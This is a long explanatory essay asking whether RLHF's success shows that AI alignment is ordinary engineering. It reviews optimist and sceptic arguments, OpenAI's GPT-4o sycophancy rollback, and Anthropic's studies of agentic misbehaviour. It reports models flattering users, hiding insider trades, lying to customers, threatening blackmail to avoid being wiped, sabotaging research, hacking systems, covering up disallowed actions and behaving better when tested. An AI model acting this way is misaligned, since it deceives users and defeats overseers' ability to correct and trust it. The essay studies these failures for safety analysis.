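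Google and Microsoft still develop language models in this world, but they sell them quietly as a cloud service for office work. Nobody talks about general intelligence or spends heavily on larger models. The companies see little reason to pay for expensive human preference data when a customer can add a list of forbidden words. Users learn to work around the models' faults. A telecom company's agent, rewarded for closing complaints quickly, starts telling customers that an engineer has already visited and found nothing wrong.

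Businesses respond to such failures with monitoring software and specific repairs. Academics eventually find that training on human preferences cuts customer complaints but makes the staff who oversee the models complacent. Companies then sell the improvement as "variance control". By 2027 they have discovered that larger models work much better, and they have the chips to scale up quickly. Progress is faster because of this late start, and people begin to worry about safety only after handing over much of their infrastructure.

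Manheim said that a story isn't evidence. He wanted his to show how much early concern about AI mattered, yet even in his story people end up training models on human preferences. They do it late and for ordinary commercial reasons, and they don't see it as a first step towards controlling more powerful systems.

One reader suggested that concern about safety might have returned in another way. A company selling AI companions could have developed large language models, some users might have come to serious harm, and governments might have started asking how to give machines human values. Manheim replied that Replika, an early companion app, began with a kind of network that didn't scale well, then switched to a model based on OpenAI's GPT-2. The reader conceded that the suggestion was probably implausible, given how little anyone had done about Meta's badly behaved chatbots. Manheim thinks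 engineers can fix one fault after another for years without concluding that they have a general problem with what their systems are trying to do.

Manheim's story removes far more than RLHF, so it can't show what difference RLHF made. If OpenAI had existed without its alignment researchers, customers would still have complained that GPT-3 ignored their instructions. Manheim probably also portrays companies as too reluctant to collect human judgments. eBay and Google both had people's ratings of their systems' output, and neither needed a theory of advanced AI to see that such data might be useful.

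More likely, companies would have spent a few years, though it is hard to say how many, filtering their models' answers and training the models to imitate the best ones before anyone used reinforcement learning on a general assistant. Julia Kreutzer and colleagues had already trained a translation system against a model of human ratings in 2018, so the idea was available. But their improvement was small, and a company that read their paper would have had to guess that the method would help a larger model much more.

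## 2023 to 2026: does RLHF show that alignment is ordinary engineering?

Whoever deserves the credit for RLHF, it worked well enough to change some people's minds about how hard the rest of alignment would be. From 2023 a number of optimists argued that chatbots behaved much better than alignment researchers had led people to expect, and that developers could go on improving them in much the same way. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

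1. Current AI models largely do what people want.
2. Developers achieved this with a simple method, which was to train the models on human judgments.
3. Similar methods have dealt with each new difficulty so far.
4. They will therefore probably deal with later difficulties too, and alignment needs no special field.

Hardly any of the optimists would accept all of it as written. Several work on alignment and want the work to continue, and the arguments of two of the best-known sceptics don't rely on the models being well behaved.

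### The optimists and where they differ

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, made one of the fullest versions of the case in early 2023, in reply to a podcast on which Eliezer Yudkowsky said AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope put the chance at about 5%. He thought that existing alignment methods usually work well with new ways of making models more capable. If someone found a better way to train a network, he thought, developers could still apply RLHF to the result, perhaps after some adjustment, which he called "ordinary engineering challenges". In a later essay he pointed out that each of OpenAI's assistants, from text-davinci-001 to GPT-4, was more robustly aligned than the one before, and he saw no strong reason for the trend to reverse.

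Pope also rejected Yudkowsky's comparisons with rocketry and computer security, where a small mistake can ruin everything. Randomly doubling a rocket's fuel tanks will make it explode, but doubling the size of a neural network usually makes it work better. A defence that stops 99% of attacks on a computer soon stops almost none, because the attackers adapt. Pope thought that a training method that produced good values 99% of the time would be close to a full solution, since the training process contains no adversary trying to defeat it. He accepted that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, and said the aim should be to avoid creating one.

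Nora Belrose relied on RLHF more directly in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), her essay against a moratorium on AI research. She listed RLHF as a success of alignment research because OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to turn "ungovernable" language models into helpful assistants. She answered the objection that RLHF also made models more capable by saying that this proved her point, since alignment and capabilities are "almost inseparable". She found it hard to imagine GPT-4 being much more aligned than it was. Users could still trick it into saying harmful things, but she pointed out that even the best people can be manipulated.

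Belrose opposed a pause partly because it would leave alignment researchers with nothing stronger than GPT-4 to study, so she did not conclude that the field was unnecessary. She complained that before GPT-3 the field had produced philosophical arguments and toy experiments of little use. She therefore treats RLHF as a point in favour of alignment research on real models and against theoretical work.

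Pope and Belrose then co-wrote an essay, "AI is easy to control". They argued that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next, and that human values can't be very complex because children learn them within a few years. Steven Byrnes's reply, *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, gives their estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI as 1%.

Matthew Barnett made a narrower claim in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). To illustrate how hard it is to specify human values, Yudkowsky had described a genie that is asked to move your mother away from a burning building and throws her out of it, because you forgot to say that you wanted her unharmed. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 doesn't make this kind of mistake. It can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and it usually does what people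 mean. He thought this nearly solved the problem of writing down human values in a form a machine can use, which MIRI researchers had called hard, but he did not claim that GPT-4 cares about those values.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion for different reasons in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. They don't rely much on training to make models safe, because a model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. They want most of the protection to come from outside the model, through monitoring, limits on what it can access and existing defences against crime. Evidence against RLHF that seriously weakened Belrose's case would therefore barely affect theirs. They also regard deception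 by AI systems as an engineering problem, and doubt that companies would give great power to a system that had not proved reliable in less important work.

### Garriga-Alonso's case for stopping

In December 2025 Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an alignment researcher who had worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, acted on the argument and quit his job. He told Transformer he quit because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

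He explains why in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, though he says he is not fully convinced. He argues that as developers applied more and more reinforcement learning, the models got better at doing what their developers intended instead of becoming ruthless. In an experiment by Apollo Research that he discusses, a model acting as a stock trader used inside information and then hid that it had done so. He thinks the model had inferred that its managers wanted the trade and would rather not know about it. The rate of such behaviour fell to nearly 0% when the standing instructions strongly discouraged it, and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. He concludes that the model was trying to please its employers and had to guess how.

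He was also struck by a 2025 experiment by Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise lies, and then rewarded the model according to the probe. The model's rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%, although nobody updated the probe during training. "Surely it can't be this easy?!" Garriga-Alonso wrote. Earlier models had learned to exploit reward models, so one would expect this one to learn to fool the probe.

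Apollo and FAR.AI, where Gleave works, exist because their founders worry about advanced AI, so much of the evidence that the field has done enough comes from people working in it. Garriga-Alonso is open about this. In a reply to Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment methods, he wrote that alignment was on track largely because Anthropic's staff were doing a great job. He thought they should continue while everyone else found other things to do. He added that "if we literally all quit now we'd be in terrible shape."

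This argument is about how many people the field needs, and it assumes that product teams would not have managed without the field. Among alignment researchers, it counts only against those who want the field to grow, and it depends on his judgment that the present effort will still be enough for much stronger models.

Others became more hopeful without drawing his conclusion. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment research. The same month, Jan Leike, by then at Anthropic, published an essay called *Alignment is not solved*, subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models as becoming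 more aligned as they become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes.

In June 2026, members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team made the opposite career choice to Garriga-Alonso's. According to Clark (2026, *Import AI 461*), they joined with a startup, Timaeus, to found a nonprofit called Sequent because they thought "alignment is not on track". They want methods that would justify more confidence in the safety of superintelligent systems.

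### Knowing what people want and acting on it

The usual reply to Barnett is that his point was never in dispute. MIRI's researchers said they had always expected a clever AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to care about them. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* makes the same objection to Pope and Belrose, arguing that knowing what people want doesn't make an AI want it.

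Barnett had anticipated this. He agreed that MIRI had never expected AI to be ignorant of human values, but he quoted its researchers saying that specifying those values was a serious problem in its own right. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares had called the enchanted broom in *Fantasia* a fairly realistic picture of AI. The broom floods the room because Mickey Mouse's instructions mention only filling a cauldron. It follows them perfectly, so the fault is in the instructions, and GPT-4 is good at avoiding faults of that kind.

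The distinction still limits what anyone can conclude from GPT-4. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett allows that its apparent ethics could be fake, but thinks it more likely that good behaviour carries over to new situations, as other things learned in training do. Belrose gives a similar answer to people who say that RLHF only teaches a model to play a nicer character. She writes that to "internalize" a goal means something like continuing to pursue it in new situations, so the question is how training generalises, which researchers already know a fair amount about.

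Her answer makes a vague worry at least partly testable. But the new situation that matters most is one in which an AI could take control and get away with it. Researchers can't safely create that situation, and a sufficiently clever AI may recognise an imitation.

Belrose also had a technical reason for optimism. Developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, and training adjusts all of them. She argued that training would almost surely make a secret plan to kill people less likely, because such a plan would not help the network earn human approval and training favours the simplest solution that performs well.

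*Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* disputes this on the grounds that training changes each number according to how much a small change in it would raise the reward. An AI that gives good answers because it wants to help earns the same reward as one that wants something else but gives the same answers because it expects bad ones to get it retrained. Replacing the second AI's goal with the first's would not raise its reward, so training does not favor that change.

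Belrose's point about simplicity may still apply. If keeping a hidden goal and working out when to conceal it takes up part of the network, training might improve performance by using that part for something else. But if the same general planning ability serves both the hidden goal and the good answers, removing the goal may free up little of the network. Neither essay shows which is closer to the truth, and RLHF's record with chatbots doesn't either, because both AIs would have produced the same record.

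Garriga-Alonso thinks the written reasoning of recent models now provides more direct evidence. It mostly looks honest. It sometimes includes plans to cheat on a task, but he says nobody has seen a model plotting to take over the world. In the discussion of his essay, a critic compared this with a chess program, which doesn't aim for good endgames until it is strong enough to recognise them, so a weak program's play doesn't show what a strong one will aim for. Garriga-Alonso replied that a chess program that could talk would talk about winning all the time, and that today's models have read plenty about why an AI might want power. They did not agree on whether current models are strong enough for the absence of such plotting to be good evidence.

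### How much of the good behaviour comes from RLHF

Another reply is that models do behave well, but RLHF deserves less of the credit. The human writing that a base model learns from is full of people explaining, apologising, cooperating and arguing about right and wrong. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei thinks models take on many humanlike motivations from this writing. The experiments with LIMA and three sample conversations fit this view, since a few examples were enough to bring out a fairly good assistant.

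Garriga-Alonso agrees, and this point is central to his optimism. He thinks models learn what is good and bad from human text, and that later training easily pushes them towards the good. This may be a sound reason to think alignment is easier than people feared, but it is separate from the success of RLHF. Developers chose to train on human text mainly because it made models capable. If that choice also gave the models decent values, the developers were partly lucky, which gives little reason to expect the same methods to solve the next problem.

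The luck may also depend on how developers train models from now on. Text prediction keeps a model close to what people write, whereas reinforcement learning rewards whatever works. Christiano compared his old forecasts with the world of 2023 and said he had been wrong to expect reinforcement learning on long tasks to matter so much, which made him more optimistic about alignment. But in January 2026 Leike wrote that reinforcement learning had become "a much bigger deal". He said it had not been obvious in advance that models would stay aligned after this change, and that some of the first models trained heavily in this way had shown worrying signs.

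Garriga-Alonso expects human text to shape a model's goals more than reinforcement learning does, because reinforcement learning selects only weakly for the kinds of goals that people fear. Hubinger is less sure, because if a task can be done well only by gaining resources and avoiding interference, any model that scores highly has learned to do both, however kind the text it was first trained on.

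### What evidence can show when both sides expected it

Many critics of RLHF say its success so far doesn't surprise them, and Christiano had also expected it to work for a while. In one forum discussion, a participant was puzzled that people with years in the field now thought RLHF might be enough. This person wrote that it had been obvious since about 2022 that RLHF would seem to work for quite a long time.

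A simple calculation shows why this matters. Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should move someone who is choosing between two theories:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under theory A / probability of the evidence under theory B)

In this illustration, someone starts out thinking three theories about alignment are equally likely. The evidence is that chatbots trained with RLHF mostly behave well. The probabilities in the middle column are invented.

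| Theory | Chance of well-behaved chatbots if it is true | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary methods will keep working | 95% | 33% | 50% |
| They will work until people can't judge the output | 85% | 33% | 45% |
| They will fail early, because human values are too complex to specify | 10% | 33% | 5% |

The evidence nearly rules out early failure. It barely separates the other two theories, which started out equally probable and end at 50% and 45%, because both led people to expect what happened. So Barnett and his critics can both be partly right. He has good evidence against anyone who thought machines would struggle to understand ordinary human wishes, but very little against Christiano.

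Barnett complained at length about people who say they expected something only after it has happened. He cited a 2019 blog post by Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov about a household robot that breaks things because nobody told it not to. He predicted that if someone now built a robot that cleaned a room properly and let people switch it off, many alignment researchers would say they had never considered this the hard part.

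The replies suggest a mixed record. Christiano said he had expected since 2017 that RLHF would work pretty well with language models, and his choice of research supports this, but he admitted he had not said so clearly in public. Shah said that when he joined the field in 2017 he had seen alignment as the problem of constructing the right objective, a view he now considered clearly wrong. Soares recalled predicting in late 2021 or early 2022 that language models would find ethical questions no harder than any others. Another commenter pointed out that GPT-3 was already out by then, so Soares may have largely changed his mind before making the prediction.

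Each year that RLHF works should count somewhat against the theory that it will eventually break down, even if that theory allows for years of success. Suppose someone thinks RLHF is bound to break down eventually, with a 10% chance each year. The chance of four good years in a row is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Someone who was undecided between this view and the view that RLHF will never break down should raise their confidence in the second view from 50% to about 60%. When another participant asked the puzzled critic whether RLHF could have broken down by now, the critic conceded that it could have, and that it was hard to be exact without having written down a forecast.

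One participant in the critic's discussion considered the situation "unreasonably dangerous", but thought models' good behaviour had carried over to unfamiliar situations better than people had reason to expect in 2022. They counted this as about one bit of evidence for the optimists, which doubles the odds that the optimists are right. Someone who gave them a 20% chance would go up to 33%, which is a real change but would not persuade most people to leave the field.

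A critic who says that RLHF will fail only with superhuman systems avoids even this small loss, but nobody can test that claim until such systems exist. Optimists can reasonably find this unsatisfying. Still, being untestable for now does not make the claim false, and there is a specific reason to expect trouble when systems become superhuman.

### Work that people can't check

RLHF depends on people being able to tell good work from bad. Stephen Casper and colleagues, in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), separated the problems that better practice could solve, such as careless labellers, from those that RLHF can't escape without other methods. The second group includes the problems that people can't judge very difficult work and can be misled.

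Leike told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Hubinger agrees. He thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, but he has doubts about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he writes that he would find it hard to choose between what Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, would want on full reflection and what an average person would want.

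Barnett answers that judging work is usually easier than doing it, an idea that RLHF's developers also relied on. This should let people supervise systems somewhat more able than themselves. It helps less when a plan would cause harm in ways nobody has thought of, because finding those harms may take as much intelligence as making the plan. People also don't always make the checks they could, as OpenAI found in 2019 when hurried labellers rewarded a summariser for copying.

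For harder work, the optimists mainly hope to use AI to supervise AI. Garriga-Alonso compares this to mathematical induction. He argues that developers already have a well-aligned model that can help them align a slightly cleverer one, which can then help with the next. As evidence for this step, he cites an experiment in which non-experts, helped by an AI, successfully supervised a more capable model. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that simple methods of this kind had worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" with models far beyond human ability.

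Hubinger calls this the main plan and thinks it has a reasonable chance, but he objects that the steps between models may be getting bigger. The evaluation group METR measures the length of task a model can complete about half the time. If successive models manage one, two, four and eight hours, the gaps between them grow from one hour to two to four. Another commenter replied that this depends on the unit, since each model is also one doubling ahead of the last. The steps also look roughly constant on scores based on how often one model beats another. Neither unit measures how much harder each model is to supervise, which is what matters.

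He also worries about models that help to build their successors. A misaligned model would not need to seize power itself if it could quietly train the next one to share its goals. Even small errors would then accumulate from one model to the next. If each of twenty steps had an independent 98% chance of preserving what the developers wanted, the chance that all twenty did would be 67%. People may catch some of these errors. Hubinger said Anthropic still relied heavily on its staff to find alignment problems and was not close to leaving that work to models.

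Another reason to be cautious about the claim that each new difficulty has been overcome is that developers test their models and, when they find bad behaviour, train until it stops appearing. Nobody has a good way to measure the gap between how aligned the models look and how aligned they are. The Windows on Theory post that presented the graphs argued that the gap can't be unlimited, because such tests are imperfect but not useless. A critic replied that models would look better and better under this process whether or not undetected faults were also disappearing.

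### Ordinary engineering also has specialists

Even if every later difficulty turned out to be an engineering problem, somebody would have to work on it. RLHF is a favourable case because companies gain from using it. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, said in his *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that no law requires a company to use RLHF, but a company that didn't would be at a disadvantage. A method that prevents a rare disaster, or a fault customers never notice, doesn't give a company that advantage. Transformer reports that Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but doesn't expect companies to achieve it without regulation, because they would need to make their systems "millions of times safer".

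Both sides cite the steam engine as a problem that engineers solved by trial and error, but steam power also had safety specialists. A rough estimate on the Alignment Forum, made with the help of AI models, is that people mainly concerned with steam safety did 15,000 to 30,000 person-years of work between about 1700 and 1900. Boiler inspectors did most of it. The same comparison puts all work on AI safety so far at 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, a range too wide to show whether the field has done a comparable amount. But nobody treats the boiler inspectors as proof that steam power wasn't ordinary engineering, and when engines ran safely, the inspectors' employers did not conclude that inspectors were unnecessary.

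## 2025 and 2026: failures of RLHF and who worked on the repairs

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies published detailed accounts of how some of their models had gone wrong, which makes it easier to see who does the repairs. In one case, users noticed the fault within days, and the company had an obvious commercial reason to fix it. In others, researchers found the fault in artificial tests before any customer was likely to encounter it.

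### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This was sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear because its training rewarded approval. It can be dangerous for someone in distress.

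OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the sycophancy arose. The company trained its updates by fine-tuning a base model on good answers and then applying reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals covered whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users liked it. The weight given to each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

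The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that ChatGPT users can click after an answer. Unlike InstructGPT's labellers, these users are usually judging a single answer to their own question, and they have no instructions on what to reward. OpenAI said the signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used its memory of a user and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

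An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 2 points and a flattering one 1, while user approval gives them 0 and 2. If approval has weight w, the total is

R = (1 − w) × main signal + w × approval

When w, the weight of approval, is 0.2, the candid answer outscores the flattering one by 1.6 to 1.2. Raising w to 0.4 puts the flattering answer ahead by 1.4 to 1.2. Two changes that each add 0.2 to w would therefore pass when tested separately but together produce a model that flatters.

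### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's automated tests of the GPT-4o update looked good, and the small number of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy. None of the tests before release measured sycophancy either. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

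OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a few people's impressions. It chose the numbers, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The trial with users was a weaker check than it appeared because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the update had just been trained to improve. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI had warned against this kind of circular test in 2019.

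Alignment researchers had also identified sycophancy specifically. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's views, and that RLHF did not remove this tendency. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. This research gave any company adding user approval to its rewards a good reason to test for sycophancy first, although it did not predict that a particular update would fail in April 2025.

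### A rollback and a promise

OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. That night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model is given before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better target, but it is still a form of approval, and someone who comes to depend on a flattering chatbot may stay satisfied with it for a long time. OpenAI went further in its second account, saying it would add tests for sycophancy and block a launch over bad behaviour even when trials with users looked good.

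The immediate repair was ordinary product work. Willison (2025) compared the second account to "a good outage postmortem", the report that engineers write after a service breaks down. OpenAI fixed the fault in about four days by restoring an earlier version, which is one of the most common repairs in software and required no theory of advanced AI. The sceptics had expected such faults to be fixed this way.

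But commercial feedback had also helped cause the fault and then led OpenAI to release the faulty model. A company that gave customers more of what they clicked on would have had no reason to stop until those customers complained. The longer-term repair was to measure something that clicks don't show, which alignment researchers had already been doing. OpenAI had both kinds of expertise but had not connected them.

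### Good behaviour in chat, bad behaviour in agents

ChatGPT's users could see the flattery in its answers. Companies were also starting to sell models as agents, which carry out longer tasks by reading files, sending emails and running programs, often with nobody watching each step.

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of misalignment that arose from reward hacking. Ordinary RLHF safety training made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks, so chat tests alone would not have revealed that the repair was incomplete.

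Anthropic had a similar problem in its products. Earlier in 2025 its researchers had put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas. In one, a model handling email learns that an engineer is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, threatened to reveal the affair. Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training, and blackmail was one of several faults it found.

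Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that such behaviour occurred largely because Anthropic's safety training had not covered these situations. They also considered whether the safety training had rewarded the behaviour by accident, or whether training for other abilities had encouraged it. The vast majority of Claude 4's safety training was RLHF on conversations without software tools, which had been enough while people mainly used the models for chat.

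They think that when safety training leaves a gap, the model falls back on what it learned from predicting text. Much of what people have written about AI is science fiction in which the AI turns on its makers, so a model that reads the prompt as the start of a dramatic story will continue it that way. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the explanation, because the safety training had been about how Claude behaves.

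Their evidence against the other two explanations is uneven. They gave a smaller model further reinforcement learning and its behaviour in the dilemmas improved, which is hard to explain if the training was the cause. But this run used only exercises meant to make the model harmless. The result is good evidence that safety training was not the cause, but much weaker evidence about the training that made the model better at coding or other work.

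The finding also complicates the optimists' argument that models learn good values from human writing. That writing includes many fictional computers that kill people, and something as minor as a model's name can affect whether it imitates them.

### What kind of training carried over

The researchers first tried to repair the model by training it on the kind of situation it had failed in. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to the tests, then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant did nothing wrong. Averaged over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), the rate of misbehaviour fell surprisingly little, from 22% to 15%.

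Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting the training examples with the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF, and the results were even worse. They think the reward model, like Claude, was a poor guide to how an AI should behave in such situations. A reward model that learned mainly from conversations can't reliably correct a model acting as an agent.

Their next attempt worked much better. They gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote the sample responses, such as to be open about its uncertainty and strongly opposed to deception, then removed the instructions before training. In the resulting examples, the assistant considered why an action would be wrong, whereas in the earlier ones it had often just ignored the opportunity to take it.

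In the most efficient training set, a user described a difficult situation in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and Claude gave advice. Claude faced no dilemma itself, had nothing at stake, and used no software tools.

| Extra training for Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
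| Similar dilemmas, good actions with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice therefore did as well as the best set of similar dilemmas, using one twenty-eighth as much text. Its quality depended heavily on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

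The last two rows of the table are not equivalent, despite their similar results. The model trained to give advice did best overall on a broader automated audit of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour on those tests but not on the separate audits. Anthropic had already trained a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, this way. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5.

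This is a problem for the view that alignment consists of fixing one bug after another. If a team trains a model until a fault no longer appears on the only test that reveals it, the model may still have the fault, and the team would have no way to detect it. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky for this reason, although they think it is sensible for a narrow problem, such as a particular trick for getting around a model's safeguards.

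### Less RLHF in the repair

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, mainly because it was faster. The researchers say reinforcement learning on the same prompts had similar effects. Another method was closer to the training of a base model. The researchers trained the model to predict documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably, all written by a language model. Although the stories were not specifically about blackmail, the rate of blackmail in one experiment fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

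A simpler change also helped. Anthropic's existing training examples for refusing harmful requests were mostly plain chats. The researchers left the requests unchanged, added descriptions of software tools irrelevant to the task, and varied the system prompts. A model trained on this mixture improved faster on the agentic tests. Any competent engineer could have made this change after learning that the problem was the gap between chat and tool use.

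The results have limits that matter for more powerful models. Most experiments used small or medium-sized models, and the researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encouraged it. After studying the constitution, models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, and the difference persisted in Opus 4.5. The models may therefore have learned some of the material as facts about a character called Claude, without fully applying it to themselves.

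Dedicated alignment researchers, including Jan Leike and Amanda Askell from the InstructGPT project, did this work. At Anthropic, alignment researchers also build the product. According to *Alignment*, the team's page on the company's website, they develop methods and datasets for training Claude and work on Claude's persona.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to pay for the repair, since few businesses would give an agent access to their email if it might blackmail their staff. But the company learned of the fault through a fictional scenario about an engineer's affair, which someone had to devise. A team that relied on customer complaints would not have learned of it until an agent did something similar to a real person.

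Some of the repair work may soon need few engineers or alignment researchers. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how Claude worked alone on ten categories of alignment failure, such as violating people's privacy. It took one category at a time, searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models. In all ten, it found a way to improve scores on public tests without making the models less capable. This supports the sceptics insofar as fixing a fault that is already defined and measured is becoming routine. However, the two sets of training data that both reached about 1% show how little a good score on one test can reveal. Anthropic itself calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

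### Safe because aligned, or because not yet able

A model might do no serious harm because it is well aligned, because people would catch it, or because it isn't capable enough. Its safety record looks the same in each case, but only the first reflects well on its alignment training.

The evaluation group METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessments of this risk several times. In October, METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4's capabilities were limited. The following March, METR (2026) called the same risk from Opus 4.6 very low but not negligible. It was less sure about Anthropic's alignment tests, because the model might notice that it was being tested and behave better than usual. People had also seen some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, so they might have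 missed more.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* made its case in a similar order. It first claimed that the models probably lacked the strong covert capabilities they would need to do serious harm unnoticed, and then argued that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

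The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. The review is still important evidence about RLHF, because the reviewers agreed with the company's conclusion but didn't think alignment training was the main reason for it. Limited capability also becomes a weaker reason with every new model. If METR is right, the absence of a catastrophe by late 2026 is weak evidence that existing methods will be enough.

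Companies also prevent harm by not releasing models. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. In April 2025 OpenAI had overruled its testers' doubts about GPT-4o because users liked the model, so shelving Astra looks like OpenAI keeping the promise it made afterwards. The decision also shows that OpenAI's training had not produced a model it considered safe enough.

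It is hard to say whether safety or commerce was the stronger motive. Delaying a finished model costs money, but so does selling companies an agent that deceives them. OpenAI saw the problem before customers did because it had people testing for it.

### Misconfiguration or misalignment

A company that has to explain a failure may prefer to call it an engineering mistake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses criticisms of Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy. One was that Anthropic had told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude hacked strangers were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and Dario Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

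The two explanations are compatible. A badly configured test can give a model access to real systems, but the model still has to attack them. An engineer would fix the configuration, and an alignment researcher would ask why the model attacked. If the company only fixes the configuration, the next configuration mistake may lead to the same behaviour.

Incidents like these have changed what some researchers work on. Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside neural networks. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the previous year the team had moved from mainly trying to understand fully how the networks work towards research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey gives attempts by AI systems to cover up disallowed actions as one reason investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

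Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Seven months earlier, Kutasov and colleagues had reported training that generalised well. The two statements are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues had also found training that generalised poorly, and had no complete explanation for the difference. They had hoped that the successful methods would keep working when scaled up, but in December colleagues at the same company were still describing poor generalisation as common.

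The other reason for the change is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Sam Marks had counted readable reasoning among the benefits that critics of alignment research overlook, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso had used it as evidence that models weren't plotting. Both arguments are weaker if less of models' reasoning is readable.

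### Past the reach of human supervision

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works on alignment at OpenAI, was more hopeful in March 2026. He argued on Windows on Theory that people could already no longer keep AI safe by supervising it reliably at scale. Alignment could have stopped improving then, "as RLHF runs out of steam", but he said it had continued to improve, which he thought was perhaps the best news about AI safety so far.

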